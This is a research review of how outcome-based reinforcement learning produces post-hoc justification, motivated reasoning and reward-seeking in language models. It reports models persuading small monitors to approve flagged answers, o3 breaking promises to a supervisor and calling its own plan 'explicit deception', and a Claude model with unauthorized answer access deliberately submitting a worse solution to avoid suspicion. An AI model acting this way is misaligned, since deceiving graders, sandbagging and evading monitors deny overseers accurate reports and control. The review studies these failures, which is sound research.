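To measure this, Wang and colleagues cut the reasoning off at several points, made the model answer each time, and plotted the average reward against the share of reasoning kept. The area under this curve is large if the model can earn the reward after only a little reasoning. During training, the area rose sharply for the copy with the loophole and stayed flat for the copy without it. Reasoning length changed in much the same way in both copies, so length alone would not have revealed the difference.

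This experiment didn't reward individual steps. Rewarding the final answer was enough to produce post-hoc justification when the model had an easier way to get that answer. The general reason, according to Liu and colleagues, is that such training rewards a correct answer without requiring it to depend on the reasoning.

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found a related effect when a model's instructions conflicted with its training. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct separately in five settings. One rewarded complying with harmful requests, and the other four rewarded recommending a safe option, a risky option, an immediate payoff or a delayed one. The reward depended only on the answer, apart from a small penalty for incorrect formatting, and training continued for ten rounds.

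Howe and Carroll then tested each model with a "constitution", a list of principles that called for the opposite behaviour. As training went on, the models followed the constitution less and argued more often that their choices complied with it. One model, which had learned to prefer immediate payoffs, dismissed a larger later benefit because it "may not even need it in a year". One model argued for safe choices against its instructions, and another argued for risky ones. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and found that it could persuade small monitoring models to approve answers they would otherwise have flagged.

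Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (motivated). One of the researchers rated 50 of the same examples, agreeing exactly on 27 and within one point on 46, but all 50 came from a single round in one setting. The judge was given the constitution, so it may have marked some reasoning as motivated partly because the model violated it. The test sets had only 58 to 62 examples, and Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once.

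In every setting except the one with harmful requests, the prompt also encouraged post-hoc reasoning by asking the model to say what it thought the correct answer was before going through the principles. With a stricter prompt without this request, the models followed the constitution more often, but in most settings they still followed it less as training went on. The prompt therefore probably explains only part of the effect.

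Motivated reasoning isn't quite the same as post-hoc justification. Howe and Carroll didn't measure when the models settled on their answers, and they note that motivated reasoning can be an accurate record of a biased thought process. Their experiment shows that rewarding answers can change the arguments a model writes, even when nobody rewards those arguments.

### When a model reasons about its grader

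*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a different problem, reward-seeking, in a frontier model. It defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what a grader rewards. This is hard to see in ordinary behaviour, because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intent will act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

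The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about its grader. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while company leaders want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its coding task.

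| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The later version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar change. Højmark and colleagues also instilled beliefs about trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The tendency to side with the grader grew during training when averaged over 14 coding evaluations, though the evidence was mixed on two of the four main evaluations. Beliefs about what users, company leaders or the law preferred showed much less change when the grader wasn't involved.

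In one published transcript, the model openly works out what the grader will reward and calls its own plan "explicit deception". This isn't in itself evidence of post-hoc justification, because the reasoning reveals why the model acts as it does. But models don't always write such thoughts down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor its reasoning mentioned.

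In one cited case, a Claude Mythos model that had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was thinking about how its work would look to someone who examined it, and it might do the same when a judge grades its steps.

Reward-seeking could therefore make judge-based step scores riskier. An ordinary policy has to happen to write a flattering step before training can reinforce it, whereas a reward-seeking policy could work out what a step judge probably scores highly and write that from the start. Højmark and colleagues didn't test this, and they present outcome-based training as the likely but unproven cause of reward-seeking.

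### What a test of step scores would need

Post-hoc justification in an agent trained on step scores is weak evidence that the scores caused it, because outcome rewards can also produce it. The training comparisons that found agents learning to take steps for show didn't measure when the agents settled on their answers. A suitable test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks for the same amount of training, one on outcomes alone and the other on outcomes plus a step score, and then compare their truncation curves using Wang and colleagues' method.

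Different scores could affect post-hoc justification differently. A judge that credits a check for "confirming" the answer directly rewards such justification. An exact hindsight ratio gives the check no advantage over answering immediately, so it would neither encourage nor discourage post-hoc justification. A penalty for extra steps would discourage separate checks, but the model might then put the same justification in the text of the remaining steps.

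The comparison would also have to control for skill. If training raises the share of questions an agent can answer without reasoning from 20% to 50%, more of its reasoning will come after it knows the answer, whichever reward it trained on. So if step scores speed up learning, they could appear to cause post-hoc justification just by producing a better agent. Researchers could avoid this by comparing copies at the same accuracy, or on questions that neither copy can answer without reasoning.

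Post-hoc justification may also come from the data a model learns from before reinforcement learning. Developers sometimes give a language model a question and its answer, have it write reasoning that connects them, and train another model on the result. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* that this teaches the second model to write as if it already knew the answer. Both copies in a matched test should therefore start from the same model.

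Peng and colleagues also tested whether telling the writing model not to reveal the answer until the end would solve the problem. They measured the text's hidden dependence on the answer by how much seeing the answer reduced the model's uncertainty about each next token, averaged over the whole text. The instruction reduced the number of words the reasoning shared with the answer but increased this dependence. They suggest that the model had to keep track of the answer to avoid it.

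That experiment changed a prompt, not a reward, but something similar could happen if developers penalized reasoning that looks post-hoc to a judge. In the worked example, the agent could stop writing that the check "confirms" its answer and express some doubt first, even though it had settled on the answer before it began.
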